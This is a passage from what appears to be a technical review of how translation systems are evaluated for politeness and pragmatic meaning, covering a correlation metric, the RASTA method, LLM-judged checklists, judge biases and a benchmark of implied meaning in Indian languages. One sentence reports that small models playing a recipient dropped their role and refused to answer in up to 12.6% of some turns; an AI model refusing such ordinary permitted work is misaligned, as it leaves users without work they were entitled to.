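A system can earn part of its score without any skill in pragmatics, simply by translating "thank you". *Comparing Styles across Languages* found that thanks and apologies signal politeness in all four languages. It also found no clear difference in politeness between "could you" and "can you". If the 2025 models learned the same pattern from these ratings, their scores would barely reflect the only softening in the Friday request.

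The raters judged short snippets from one kind of workplace, and the models score the text alone. *Okutte kurenai?* would therefore get the same score whether the employee sent it to a friend or a superior.

### What a correlation misses

Suppose a system translates three messages, one rude, one neutral and one polite:

| | Rude | Neutral | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
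| Translation | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The system has removed most of the rudeness and all of the politeness, but A is a perfect 1, because the translations' scores still rise in a straight line with the sources' scores. A system that made every message ruder by 0.3 would also get 1. The correlation stays the same under any change of the form

translation score = a + b × source score

as long as b is positive. An evaluator could catch both problems by also reporting the average difference between the scores (−0.05 in the table) and the ratio of their spreads (one sixth).

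A also depends on which messages are in the test. If all the sources were ordinary office emails with scores near 0.6, the models' errors would be much larger than the differences between the emails, and A could be low even for a good system. Values of A from two different collections of text are therefore not comparable.

An important advantage of correlation over the ideal of equal scores is that it doesn't require a score of 0.6 to mean the same thing in both languages.

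### The pull towards neutral politeness

A can't detect a narrower range, so Havaldar and colleagues checked for one separately by comparing the politeness of native speakers' texts with that of translations from English. The spread of the scores (their standard deviation) was smaller for the translations, falling from 0.23 to 0.17 in Spanish, from 0.20 to 0.09 in Japanese and from 0.20 to 0.13 in Chinese. Very rude and very polite texts were fairly common among those by native speakers but rare among the translations. If this is right, translations of the manager's angry message about the figures would tend to be bland.

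However, the figures for native text seem to be human ratings. In *Comparing Styles across Languages*, the ratings have standard deviations of 0.93, 0.82 and 0.80 on a scale from −2 to 2. Dividing by four converts these to 0.23, 0.205 and 0.20 on the 0–1 scale, which match the 2025 figures. The translations' scores, by contrast, come from the models. A model trained to minimise its errors tends to predict scores near the average when its predictions are uncertain, so its scores would be less spread out than human ratings even for native text.

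A rough estimate of this effect is possible. For a well-calibrated model,

(spread of scores)² = (spread of ratings)² − (typical error)²

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error on test texts, which was 0.164 for Spanish, 0.160 for Japanese and 0.147 for Chinese. For Japanese, the expected spread is √(0.20² − 0.16²) = 0.12. The second row below gives these estimates, and the others are the paper's figures:

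| | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native text, as reported | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Native text, as the models would probably score it | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Translations in the main comparison | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On this estimate, the narrowing in the main comparison disappears for Spanish and nearly disappears for Chinese. Some of it remains for Japanese, but most of the drop from 0.20 to 0.09 would be due to the scoring model. GPT-4's range is still somewhat narrow in all three languages, so there is probably a pull towards neutrality, but a much weaker one than the paper suggests. Running the native texts through the same models would settle the question with little effort.

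The models' errors also limit how well they can score a single message. The average error for politeness was 0.157, which is larger than the whole spread of the Japanese or Chinese translations. If one Japanese translation scores 0.5 and another 0.6, an evaluator can't conclude that the second is more polite. Part of this error comes from the labels. The raters' agreement (kappa) was only 0.186, so an average of three ratings is an unreliable estimate of what native speakers think.

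Translation systems don't necessarily flatten every aspect of tone. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) tested two systems on Italian science fiction, and both used more emotion words in English than the originals did in Italian. However, the word list used to count them was first built for English, so it may simply match more English words than Italian ones. A smaller test compared translations of a passage by Margaret Atwood with a published human translation. About a third of the words in both GPT-4's version and the human one were on an Italian list of emotion words. The politeness study also needs human translations for comparison, since professional translators may tone down extremes too.

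### Comparison with GEMBA and CometKiwi

Havaldar and colleagues also checked whether common quality metrics reflect style alignment. For the six systems, A's correlation with GEMBA ranged from −0.37 to 0.24, and its correlation with CometKiwi from −0.55 to −0.17. The correlation between the two metrics was much higher, from 0.29 to 0.89.

Since A is a single number for a whole set of texts, these correlations must compare language pairs rather than individual translations. A negative correlation means that pairs with high CometKiwi scores tended to have low A. That could happen if CometKiwi gave higher scores to some languages, or to some of the three collections of text. The correlation doesn't show that CometKiwi gives a higher score to the ruder of two translations of the same email. Scores for individual translations, such as those from checklists, can test that more directly.

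### RASTA

The paper's remedy is RASTA (Retrieval-Augmented STylistic Alignment), which shows the LLM examples of how native speakers express the desired level of politeness. It finds these examples with an embedding model, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that similar texts have similar lists.

Let μ(L, S) be the average embedding of native texts in language L with politeness level S, and μ(L₁→L₂, S) the average for translations of such texts from L₁ into L₂. RASTA calculates two differences and subtracts one from the other:

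v_native = μ(L₂, S) − μ(L₁, S)

v_trans = μ(L₁→L₂, S) − μ(L₁, S)

v_align = v_native − v_trans = μ(L₂, S) − μ(L₁→L₂, S)

The source language's average cancels out, so for polite messages translated from English into Japanese, v_align is the vector from translated polite Japanese to native polite Japanese.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average embedding is (2, 1) for polite English, (3, 1) for its Japanese translations and (4, 3) for native polite Japanese. Then v_native is (2, 2), v_trans is (1, 0) and v_align is (1, 2). RASTA adds v_align to the embedding of the message to be translated, so a polite English email at (2, 2) moves to (3, 4). It picks the five native Japanese texts whose embeddings are most similar to that point and puts them in the prompt.

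Applying this step to the English text is slightly odd, since v_align describes how to correct a translation. But it makes sense if the embedding model places a text and its translation close together, as multilingual models are designed to do.

Havaldar and colleagues compared RASTA with a simple request to translate and with a longer prompt that asks the model to preserve the style. These are GPT-4's values of A for politeness:

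| Into | Simple prompt | "Preserve style" prompt | RASTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Spanish | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Japanese | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The improvement in Japanese is large, though the longer prompt alone achieved about half of it. RASTA scored 0.70 with the same Japanese scoring model, which suggests that the model wasn't the main reason for the low score of 0.39.

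In one example, a Japanese editor objects to a request to remove something, using the verb *komarimasu*, literally "be troubled". The Japanese source scores 0.25. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 wrote "I'm in trouble if I'm asked to remove it", which loses the objection and scores 0.566. With RASTA, it wrote that the request was "rather inconvenient", which scores 0.277.

Switching from the simple prompt to RASTA barely changed the average GEMBA score (95.18 to 95.13) or the average CometKiwi score (0.78 to 0.77). This is better evidence than the correlations are that the two metrics don't capture whatever A measures. With the smaller Llama model, RASTA raised A from 0.52 to 0.63, but the GEMBA score fell from 90 to 85 because Llama copied information from the examples into its translations.

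It isn't clear that the examples caused GPT-4's gains. RASTA's prompt also gives the source's politeness as a number out of 1 and asks for a translation with a similar level, which the "preserve style" prompt doesn't do. A fair test would include a prompt with the number but no examples. The examples also come from the texts used to train the scoring models. A translation that imitates them may be more likely to get the intended score from those models without sounding any better to a Japanese reader.

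The human test avoids this problem. For each of Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, three bilingual speakers compared 30 RASTA translations with 30 from the "preserve style" prompt and chose which of each pair better preserved the politeness of the original. The majority preferred RASTA in 61% of cases, or about 55 out of 90. Chance could plausibly produce a result almost that high, and the raters' choices correlated at only 0.167. Before starting, the raters also had to confirm that a translation that preserves politeness "may contain new or modified information", which could have made them more tolerant of free translations. RASTA probably helps, but people noticed much less of a difference than the rise in A suggests.

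### Whether 0.6 means the same in two languages

On the 0–1 scale, the average human rating was 0.51 in English and Spanish, 0.58 in Japanese and 0.47 in Chinese. A text rated 0.6 is therefore ordinary for Japanese talk pages but noticeably polite for Chinese ones. A system that translated a Japanese text rated 0.6 into a Chinese text rated 0.6 would satisfy the ideal of equal scores. But if the aim is to keep the text's distance from the average in its language, the Chinese version should score about 0.49.

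Japanese editors may really be more polite, Japanese raters may be more lenient, or the Japanese for "slightly polite" may be a weaker label than its Chinese equivalent. Nobody rated texts in more than one language, so the data can't separate these explanations. Some earlier datasets centred each rater's scores on neutral, which removes differences in leniency. The 2023 team chose not to, because that would also have removed any real difference between the cultures.

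Some of their examples suggest a real difference in norms. A model labelled a message asking another editor to "stop editing as soon as possible" as polite in English, but labelled its direct Chinese translation as rude. A bilingual speaker agreed that the Chinese sounded more aggressive. There is also common ground between languages. Srinivasan and Choi (2022), in *TyDiP*, collected ratings in nine languages and found that models could recognise politeness fairly well in languages for which they had no politeness training.

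Other automatic scores have the same problem. In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026), a program that detects negative sentiment flagged 591 of 1,620 LLM answers in English (36%), but only 77 of 11,313 in seven other languages (under 1%). The English answers may have been more negative, or the program may have worked differently in English. The results don't show which.

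Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, meaning that a given score reflects the same amount of what it measures in every group. They have long tested questionnaires for it, but according to *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), researchers have hardly applied it to tests of LLMs. One exception is *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a project on detecting grievances in five languages, which combines results across languages only if the scores pass a test of invariance.

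Bilingual translators could write pairs of messages that they consider equally polite in English and Japanese, and other bilingual speakers could check them. If the classifiers gave the English messages an average score of 0.55 and the Japanese ones 0.65, an evaluator would expect a gap of 0.10 between an original and a good translation. The gap might be different for rude messages, so the pairs would have to cover the whole range from rude to polite.

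## Checklists scored by a language model

A trained classifier gives *Okutte kurenai?* the same politeness score whoever it is addressed to. An LLM judge can take the recipient into account if its instructions describe the situation, but an evaluator can't tell what went wrong from a single overall score, like GEMBA's. *Ask, Don't Judge* proposes splitting the judgement into small yes/no questions that an LLM answers independently.

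*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) applied this idea to dialogue. Its checklists catch cold or overfamiliar translations that score well on standard metrics. The pass rates are less reliable because they depend heavily on which models wrote and answered the checklist.

### From a subtitle to a pass rate

The dialogue comes from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles, in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. Haznitrama and Oh picked 500 hard-looking lines for each of the six language pairs and used each line in both directions. After they removed offensive content and personal data, 5,624 scenarios remained. Each one goes through five steps:

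1. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads up to 15 preceding lines and two following ones, and describes the speakers, their relationship, the setting and the purpose.
2. It then analyses the line's speech act, the balance of power, any threat to face, and the register the target language needs. From this it writes yes/no criteria.
3. A system translates the line.
4. A small LLM, playing the recipient, replies to the translation.
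5. An LLM judge, again Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives all of this and answers each criterion with a short reason.

The first two steps produce much the same record that an evaluator would write by hand for the Friday request, except that a model guesses the relationship from a few subtitles.

The criteria have three layers. Semantic criteria cover facts, names and numbers. Pragmatic criteria cover the speech act, tone and purpose. Cultural-social criteria cover honorifics, register and face. Here is a constructed checklist for *okutte kurenai?* sent to a superior:

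| Layer | Criterion | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Asks for the figures | Yes |
| Semantic | Keeps the Friday deadline | Yes |
| Pragmatic | Reads as a request | Yes |
| Pragmatic | Sounds courteous to this reader | No |
| Cultural-social | Has a polite verb ending | No |
| Cultural-social | Uses a humble or respectful verb | No |
| Cultural-social | Avoids a word for "you" | Yes |

The score for a scenario is

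p = criteria met ÷ all criteria

which is 4 ÷ 7, or 57%, in this case. A system's pass rate is the average of p over all scenarios.

Real checklists average 16.2 criteria, of which 2.9 are semantic, 6.2 pragmatic and 7.1 cultural-social. Haznitrama and Oh chose this balance because existing metrics already cover meaning. A translation that met every pragmatic and cultural-social criterion but asked for the wrong figures on the wrong day could score about 82%, so the overall rate is a poor guide to whether a translation is safe to send.

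The simulated reply is a questionable addition. The judge's instructions include using the reply to consider whether communication succeeded, but a request's force doesn't depend on its effect. The small models also sometimes dropped their role and refused to answer, in up to 12.6% of Bengali turns for one system. Excluding those turns changed the pass rates by only about 0.3 points on average.

### Two criteria out of 23

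In the paper's opening example, an Indonesian speaker tells someone called Zhiya that they can't change what happened in the past. Google Translate's Korean version is *Zhiya, gwageo-e ireonan ireun uriga bakkul su eopseumnida*, which means the same thing. CometKiwi scored it 0.895, in the top quarter of its scores. The translation met two of the 23 criteria on its checklist, a pass rate of 0.09.

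Haznitrama and Oh say the translation is too cold and needs a warm tone. The ending *-seumnida* belongs to the formal *hapsyo* style, which would be normal in a news broadcast but is odd from someone offering comfort. Neither CometKiwi nor Google Translate had any information about the scene, so Google Translate had to guess the relationship between speaker and listener.

Still, 0.09 seems very low for a sentence with the right facts. The only stated fault is the tone, so many of the 21 failed criteria probably describe that one fault in different words. In the constructed checklist above, one badly chosen verb form likewise fails three criteria. The framework removes criteria with nearly the same wording, but not those that fail for the same reason. Anyone who uses such a checklist should check how many separate faults caused a low score.

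### Results for ten systems

The study compared seven LLMs with three dedicated translation systems: Google Translate, NLLB-200 and SeamlessM4T v2. The appendices give exact overall figures for four of the LLMs, along with a second version that gives more weight to the criteria that systems failed most often:

| System | Pass rate (%) | Weighted by difficulty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.8 | 83.5 |
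| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Tiny Aya | 44.1 | 29.3 |

The weighting lowers the scores but leaves the order of all ten systems unchanged. Every LLM except the small Tiny Aya beat the dedicated systems. But the LLMs received a description of the scene and a detailed translation brief, while the dedicated systems received only the sentence. A system that isn't told the listener is a boss is likely to fail criteria about addressing a boss. Haznitrama and Oh acknowledge the unequal inputs but didn't run a comparison with equal ones, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how much better the LLMs translate.

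Every system did best on the semantic layer and worst on the cultural-social one. These are the averages across all ten, after pooling similar criteria into groups that count equally:

| Layer | Into Korean (%) | Into Arabic (%) | Into Indonesian (%) | Into Bengali (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 83.2 | 69.9 | 84.4 | 85.3 |
| Pragmatic | 66.8 | 56.8 | 75.1 | 71.7 |
| Cultural-social | 55.6 | 51.4 | 66.0 | 67.9 |

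Korean has the largest drop, nearly 28 points, which is plausible for a language that marks the relationship between speaker and listener in every verb ending. Arabic scores lowest on every layer. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro translated a remark between Korean friends into formal Standard Arabic and used a masculine form for the speaker, although the context shows she is a woman. Magdy and colleagues found the same tendency to use Standard Arabic in translations into the dialects.

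The instructions for writing the checklist contribute to the decline. They require the model to name two or three specific ways the line could go wrong culturally, and to base at least one cultural-social criterion on them. The semantic layer has no such rule, so the cultural-social layer is a harder test by design. Systems often fail it, but the results can't show how much harder politeness is for them than meaning.

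### Conversations of six turns

Haznitrama and Oh also had some of the systems translate whole conversations. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash met 92% to 94% of the criteria for individual turns, while NLLB-200 and Tiny Aya met 45% to 47%. A separate checklist for the finished conversation included, for example, whether the translation was consistent from turn to turn. Gemini and Qwen scored only one or two points lower on this checklist than on individual turns, and NLLB-200 scored four points lower.

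Showing Flash Lite the earlier turns raised its score by 0.2 to 2.4 points, depending on the language pair, and only three of the six gains were statistically significant. A user who pastes in an email thread may gain more, because each turn in the study already came with a description of the scene. When LLMs played both speakers live, each reacting to the translations, the scores were close to those from fixed transcripts. Fixed transcripts are much cheaper to run and seem good enough for this kind of test.

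The two stronger systems scored about 16 points higher on conversations than on single lines. The conversation checklists are shorter, with 5.5 criteria per turn, and their instructions are less demanding. When Haznitrama and Oh used them to rescore opening turns that already had a single-line score, the scores rose by 22 to 24 points. This pilot had only five conversations per system, and the gap shrank to between 6 and 9 points in a larger test with a more thorough conversation checklist. Pass rates are therefore meaningful only for comparing systems on the same checklist, and a rate of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of the communication succeeded.

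### Four translation briefs

Seven LLMs also translated about 1,090 difficult scenarios with four different briefs. These are the pass rates for all seven together and for the models that gained the most and the least:

| Brief | All seven (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Tiny Aya (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no description of the scene | 36.4 | 40.3 | 25.9 |
| Direct, with the description | 40.3 | 44.9 | 28.7 |
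| Specification of purpose, audience and tone | 49.0 | 64.1 | 28.1 |
| Cultural context | 51.3 | 75.2 | 30.2 |

The last brief includes notes on how the two languages and cultures differ, and encourages the model to translate freely.

The direct briefs instruct the model to translate literally and not to "adapt tone or register", unlike a user's plain "Translate this into Korean". Translations that follow these instructions then lose points on the checklist. The rise from 40.3% to 49.0% therefore combines the benefit of a specification with the effect of removing the ban on adaptation. The plain prompt in Tenzer and colleagues' study had no such ban, and Japanese readers found most of its translations acceptable. The rise from 36.4% to 40.3% is easier to interpret because only the description of the scene changed. But the ban still applied, so the models had little freedom to use the description.

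The gain from the cultural notes is also hard to interpret. It could be inflated because the same notes went into the instructions for writing the checklists, so a model that received them had a preview of what the criteria would cover. But Haznitrama and Oh also chose some of the difficult scenarios because Flash Lite had failed them with its usual brief, the cultural one, which biased the comparison against that brief. Without Flash Lite, the average gain from the last step rises from 2.3 points to about 4.

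The strongest model gained 35 points from the first brief to the last, and Tiny Aya gained four. This may explain why Fong and Hayashi, who used a small Llama model, found the benefits of prompting "inconsistent and limited".

### Why other metrics stop agreeing

Across all ten systems, the checklist scores correlate moderately with four standard metrics, at 0.32 for CometKiwi and between 0.30 and 0.53 for GEMBA-MQM, MQM-APE and RATE, which prompt an LLM. Within the two strongest systems, the correlations are almost zero.

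A weak system sometimes garbles a sentence completely. CometKiwi gives that translation a low score, and the translation also fails most of its checklist criteria, so the two measures agree. A strong system rarely garbles anything, so its CometKiwi scores vary mainly with small differences in wording, which have little to do with the tone and register that mainly determine its checklist scores. The three LLM-based metrics ran on the same model as the checklist judge, so they disagree with the checklist because the model was given a different question.

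Of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations that a metric ranked in its top quarter, 10.3% to 12.2%, depending on the metric, met no more than 60% of their criteria. Of those in the bottom quarter, 62.0% to 69.6% met at least 90%. The second result is less surprising given the system's average of 89.8%, since many of its translations would do well wherever a metric ranked them. The first matters more for users, because a company might send those translations without checking them. In 131 cases, about 2% of the total, CometKiwi's score was in the top quarter and GEMBA-MQM and MQM-APE found no errors, but the translation failed at least half its criteria.

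A near-zero correlation doesn't show that the checklist is right, because random numbers wouldn't correlate with CometKiwi either. Whether the checklist is right depends on how accurate the judge's answers are.

### Four tests of the judge

Haznitrama and Oh compared three possible judges using four tests. They removed the evidence needed for a criterion to see whether the judge still answered yes. They reworded criteria without changing the meaning. They also reversed criteria, so that "Does it use a polite ending?" might become "Does it fail to use a polite ending?" In the last test, they inserted a single fault into a translation and checked whether the judge found it.

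| Judge | Missing evidence | Answers changed by rewording | Accuracy lost after reversal | Planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Passed | 2.2% | 6.1 points | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Passed | 3.0% | 23.7 points | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Passed | 2.7% | 58.0 points | 81% |

In the reversal test, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 38.6%, which is worse than chance. It had apparently learned that "yes" was the expected answer. Because "yes" always means success in the benchmark itself, a judge with this bias would look accurate while inflating every score. The other three tests did not reveal the bias.

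Other judges have a milder version of the problem. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models a question and its negation, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. All of the models sometimes contradicted themselves, from about 6% of the time for GPT-5-mini to 66% for the smallest Llama. Llama models tended to agree, while OpenAI's tended to reject. None of the questions was about politeness, but the test is simple enough to run on any checklist.

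Gemini did best on the reversal test, which is partly why Haznitrama and Oh chose it. GPT-5.4 found more of the planted faults. All three judges found fewer of them on the cultural-social layer than on the semantic one.

### Agreement with native speakers

Eleven native speakers of the target languages then answered a sample of the criteria. Gemini's answers matched theirs 75.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.403. The formula for kappa is

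κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

These two figures imply that chance alone would give about 59% agreement, so the judge achieved 40% of the possible improvement over chance. GPT-5.4 did worse, with 69.2% agreement and a chance-corrected score of 0.328.

The native speakers agreed with each other only 69% to 77% of the time in the three languages with reported figures, so the judge could hardly have done much better. They didn't see the source text, because the researchers couldn't find people fluent in both languages for all 12 translation directions. Someone who reads only the Korean translation can tell whether it sounds cold, but not whether the Indonesian source did too. The native speakers marked 8% to 17% of their answers as unsure.

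Haznitrama and Oh write that agreement between people and judge declines from the semantic to the cultural-social layer. Their figures support this in only two of the four languages:

| Target language | Semantic (%) | Pragmatic (%) | Cultural-social (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 88.5 | 89.6 | 88.3 |
| Bengali | 84.4 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| Indonesian | 75.9 | 69.2 | 67.0 |
| Korean | 72.5 | 72.7 | 78.9 |

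In Arabic, agreement between people and the judge is about the same on every layer, while in Korean it is highest on the cultural-social layer. Perhaps Korean verb endings give both people and the judge something definite to check. Jeong and colleagues' program for checking such endings works for the same reason. When the four languages are pooled, agreement on the three layers is about 79%, 74% and 75%, so scores on the pragmatic layer are as doubtful as those on the cultural-social one.

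The judge was also stricter than the native speakers. When Haznitrama and Oh used the human answers to adjust the scores for the whole dataset, the average rose from 61% to 80% in Korean, by 12 to 14 points in Bengali and Indonesian, and by two points in Arabic. The adjustments were smallest on the semantic layer. If the native speakers are right, the gap between how well the systems convey meaning and how well they handle manners is smaller than the headline results suggest. But the native speakers may have been too generous, since they couldn't tell when a pleasant sentence misrepresented the original.

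### Social criteria in other studies

Research on other tasks has found similar results. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six LLMs answer yes/no questions about the same chatbot responses in English and in translation into five other languages. A reliable judge should give the same verdict in every language. The judges were least reliable on cultural sensitivity, one of six criteria. On responses that gave advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts matched across languages 89% of the time, but its agreement was only 0.19 on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. GPT-4o Mini's verdicts matched 100% of the time, evidently because it gave every response the same verdict. The percentage of matching verdicts can therefore be high even when a judge doesn't distinguish between responses.

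Adding more LLM judges doesn't necessarily help. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five LLMs and three people rated answers to questions about culture. On task quality, agreement between LLMs and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On two criteria that were more subjective, it was only 58% and 66% as high, although the LLMs agreed with one another more closely.

Hints are especially difficult. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an LLM use Brown and Levinson's strategies to label feedback on people's performances. It recognised all 31 bald remarks but only one of the 14 off-record ones, which hint at the speaker's opinion. Li and colleagues point out that the human annotators knew what the speaker really thought, which a remark like "It was interesting" doesn't reveal. In another part of the study, an LLM rewrote remarks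 from a party game as hints. The hints passed automatic checks that their meaning was intact, including two yes/no questions to an LLM. Only one of the 13 hints kept its meaning according to both researchers who judged them, although one researcher was much stricter than the other.

LLM judges do better with an explicit standard. In *The Culture Within* (2026), two LLM judges decided whether responses followed a documented cultural norm. On the 20 responses that three people had each labelled, each judge matched the majority label 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. Here too the judges were usually stricter than the people. Merx and colleagues gave an LLM judge the source and the instruction about audience and tone, and the judge's ratings of translation quality correlated with native speakers' at 0.73 or higher in all five languages. For the Friday request, this suggests giving the judge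 real emails from juniors to seniors, not just asking whether the translation is "culturally appropriate".

### One model in three roles

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the criteria, judged the translations and ranked first. Models that judge by yes/no criteria tend to favour their own output. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that this bias shifted scores on a medical benchmark by up to 10 points, and that GPT-5 raised its own score by about four points. Criteria about communication were more prone to the bias than criteria about accuracy. Criteria that describe a fault were also more prone to it, so including some to catch a judge that always answers yes may increase the bias. Panels of several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

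Haznitrama and Oh checked Gemini for self-preference by having Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro judge the same translations. Gemini scored its own translations 0.3 points higher than Grok did and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek did, so they conclude that it showed no self-preference. But Gemini scored translations by Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash 10 to 22 points lower than the other two judges did. Pombal and colleagues define self-preference relative to how a judge scores unrelated models, and by that standard Gemini favoured itself considerably.

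This pattern could arise without bias if Gemini detects more faults, since weaker systems have more faults to detect. Gemini also scored Flash Lite harshly, although the two belong to the same family, and DeepSeek had already been shown to answer yes too often. The data can't settle whether Gemini is biased, and the answer affects the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Flash Lite by 13 points, and a different judge might remove most of that lead.

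The check also covers only the judging, not the criteria. Criteria written by a model determine what counts as a good translation, and the model's own translations probably reflect the same assumptions. Having native speakers write some of the checklists would test this. When Haznitrama and Oh asked their annotators how meaningful the existing criteria were, the average rating ranged from 4.3 out of 5 for Bengali to 3.1 for Korean.

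### Whose norms the criteria enforce

The checklists don't apply one consistent standard of appropriateness. In one example, a Bengali speaker refuses something bluntly, and Gemini's Indonesian translation, which keeps the bluntness, meets nine of 23 criteria. The paper faults it for not attributing the refusal to circumstances. This standard follows Indonesian norms, and it would be wrong if the speaker meant to be blunt. In another example, a Bengali superior speaks sarcastically to a subordinate, and the Korean translation fails because its endings are too polite. Here the standard is to preserve the effect of the source. Each standard may be right for its scene, but a model chose it from a few lines of dialogue, and the pass rate doesn't show which one it chose.

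The data contain less deliberate rudeness than real conversation because the filter for offensive content removed ordinary insults and swearing. It cut about 6% of the original lines, the ones a system is most likely to make more polite than the speaker intended.

Subtitles are also an odd sample of how people talk. Scriptwriters invent the dialogue, and most of the films were not originally in any of the four languages, so many of the source lines are themselves translations. The Indonesian line addressed to Zhiya, which looks like a Chinese name, is probably one of them. Its tone may reflect a subtitler's habits as much as the way Indonesians comfort a friend.

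## Where the failures come from

A checklist can show that a translation is too cold without showing why. The model may have misread the source, for example by treating a polite refusal as a promise. It may have interpreted the message correctly but lacked information about who was writing to whom. Or it may have had all the information it needed and still written in its usual style.

Each explanation needs a different test. Suppose the Friday request comes out too casual in Japanese. An evaluator can ask the model what the English sentence does, and a correct answer makes it unlikely that the model misread it. The evaluator can then add that a junior employee is writing to a senior colleague. If the Japanese improves, the model probably lacked that information. If it doesn't, the evaluator can ask for a humble verb by name. If the model then gets the verb right, it could already produce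 the form but didn't use it unprompted.

### Hints taken literally

In *VakyArth*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether five LLMs understand implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Four native speakers, one per language, wrote the 578 items. These cover speech acts, implied meanings, social conventions, words whose meaning depends on the situation, such as "here" and "tomorrow", and how sentences in a paragraph fit together.

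There are three kinds of task. In multiple-choice questions, the model picks the best interpretation of an utterance from four options, including a tempting but wrong literal reading. In inference questions, it decides whether a statement follows from a passage ("entailment"), contradicts it, or does neither. In translation tasks, it translates a passage into English.

The models often missed soft refusals. A Hindi speaker who answers an invitation with *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("Let's see, I'll try") is politely saying no, but the models predicted that she would come. They also took a Tamil host's *enna avasaram* ("What's the rush?") as a question about an emergency, when the host was urging a guest to stay. In another Tamil item, a mother tells departing guests to wet their hands and go, which is a traditional invitation to stay and eat. Three models interpreted this as an instruction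 to eat at home, and two as a request to wash their hands.

These mistakes mostly lean toward the literal meaning. When a model got a multiple-choice question wrong, it chose the literal option 59.1% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected if it had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the inference task, when the right answer was "contradiction", the models answered "entailment" 53.8% of the time and "contradiction" only 23.1%.

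How well a model seems to understand also depends on the question format. On Hindi speech acts, the five models got 90% to 100% of the multiple-choice questions right but only 45% to 73% of the inference questions. Each figure comes from about ten questions, but multiple choice was easier for every model in every language. A model may recognise a refusal when it is listed as an option but miss it otherwise. Some apparent misreadings could therefore come from a habit of reading literally rather than a lack of knowledge.

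The inference scores need particular caution because some of the official answers are debatable. In one item, a father tells his son that he has said something 100 times. The model must judge the statement that he has said it 99 times before. The official answer is "contradiction", though a careful reader could choose "neither". "Contradiction" is also the official answer for 57.5% of the items, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored higher than Gemma-4-31B (43%) and Command-A (46%), two of the stronger models.

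Spelling accounts for some of the errors too. The main tests use Latin letters, as many Indians do when they type. Switching to each language's own script raised multiple-choice accuracy from 70.6% to 76.5%.

### Recognising a hint and translating it

A model that recognises implied meaning in a language doesn't necessarily translate that language well. Sarvam-105B, which had special training in Indian languages, got about 80% of the Malayalam multiple-choice questions right, but its translations from Malayalam had an average COMET score of only 0.36. Command-A got only about half of the Tamil questions right but averaged 0.74 on translation. Singh and colleagues conclude that recognising pragmatic meaning and expressing it in another language are separate abilities.

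That is plausible, but these averages don't show whether a model that misreads a particular utterance also mistranslates it. A score of 0.36 also suggests a more basic problem than missed hints. And a translator doesn't always have to understand a hint to translate it. "Let's see, I'll try" can be a soft refusal in English too, so a literal translation works even if the model predicts that the speaker will turn up, though a literal translation of "Wet your hands and go" fails.

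Native speakers, again one per language, rated 416 of the translations from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the pragmatic intent:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | The intent is fully preserved, including tone and implied meaning |
| 4 | A minor nuance is lost |
| 3 | The core intent survives, but the tone or cultural nuance is lost |
| 2 | The translation is too literal and loses part of the intent |
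| 1 | The intent is lost, or the translation is misleading |

Raters were instructed not to reward fluent translations that missed the implied meaning, and not to deduct much for grammar mistakes. These instructions suit a test of politeness much better than the usual request for "perfect meaning and grammar".

COMET still agreed well with these ratings (correlation 0.81), but the data don't clearly identify a weakest area. Singh and colleagues say that automatic metrics are weakest on implied meaning and on words whose meaning depends on the situation, but COMET's correlations there were 0.81 and 0.80. Its lowest was 0.76, for speech acts, which had one of the highest correlations when they compared rankings instead of scores. The overall agreement probably comes in large part from mixing good and bad systems. In the checklist study of film dialogue, similar agreement almost vanished within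 the two strongest systems.

In the most striking disagreement between COMET and the human rater, a Malayalam speaker says "Don't come here; stay where you are", and Qwen3-32B translates the first part as "Come here". COMET gave the translation 0.78, and the human rater gave it 1 out of 5. The mistake could send someone to the wrong gate of a station, but it is a poor example of a missed hint because the model simply dropped the negative.

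All five models have open weights, and none was among the strongest available in 2026. A leading commercial model may recognize many of these hints.

### Insults in polite form

Misreading can also make a hostile message sound friendly. In a Punjabi item from the same benchmark, an aunt greets a late arrival by saying that the VIP has come, so the programme can start. All five models took this as a warm welcome.

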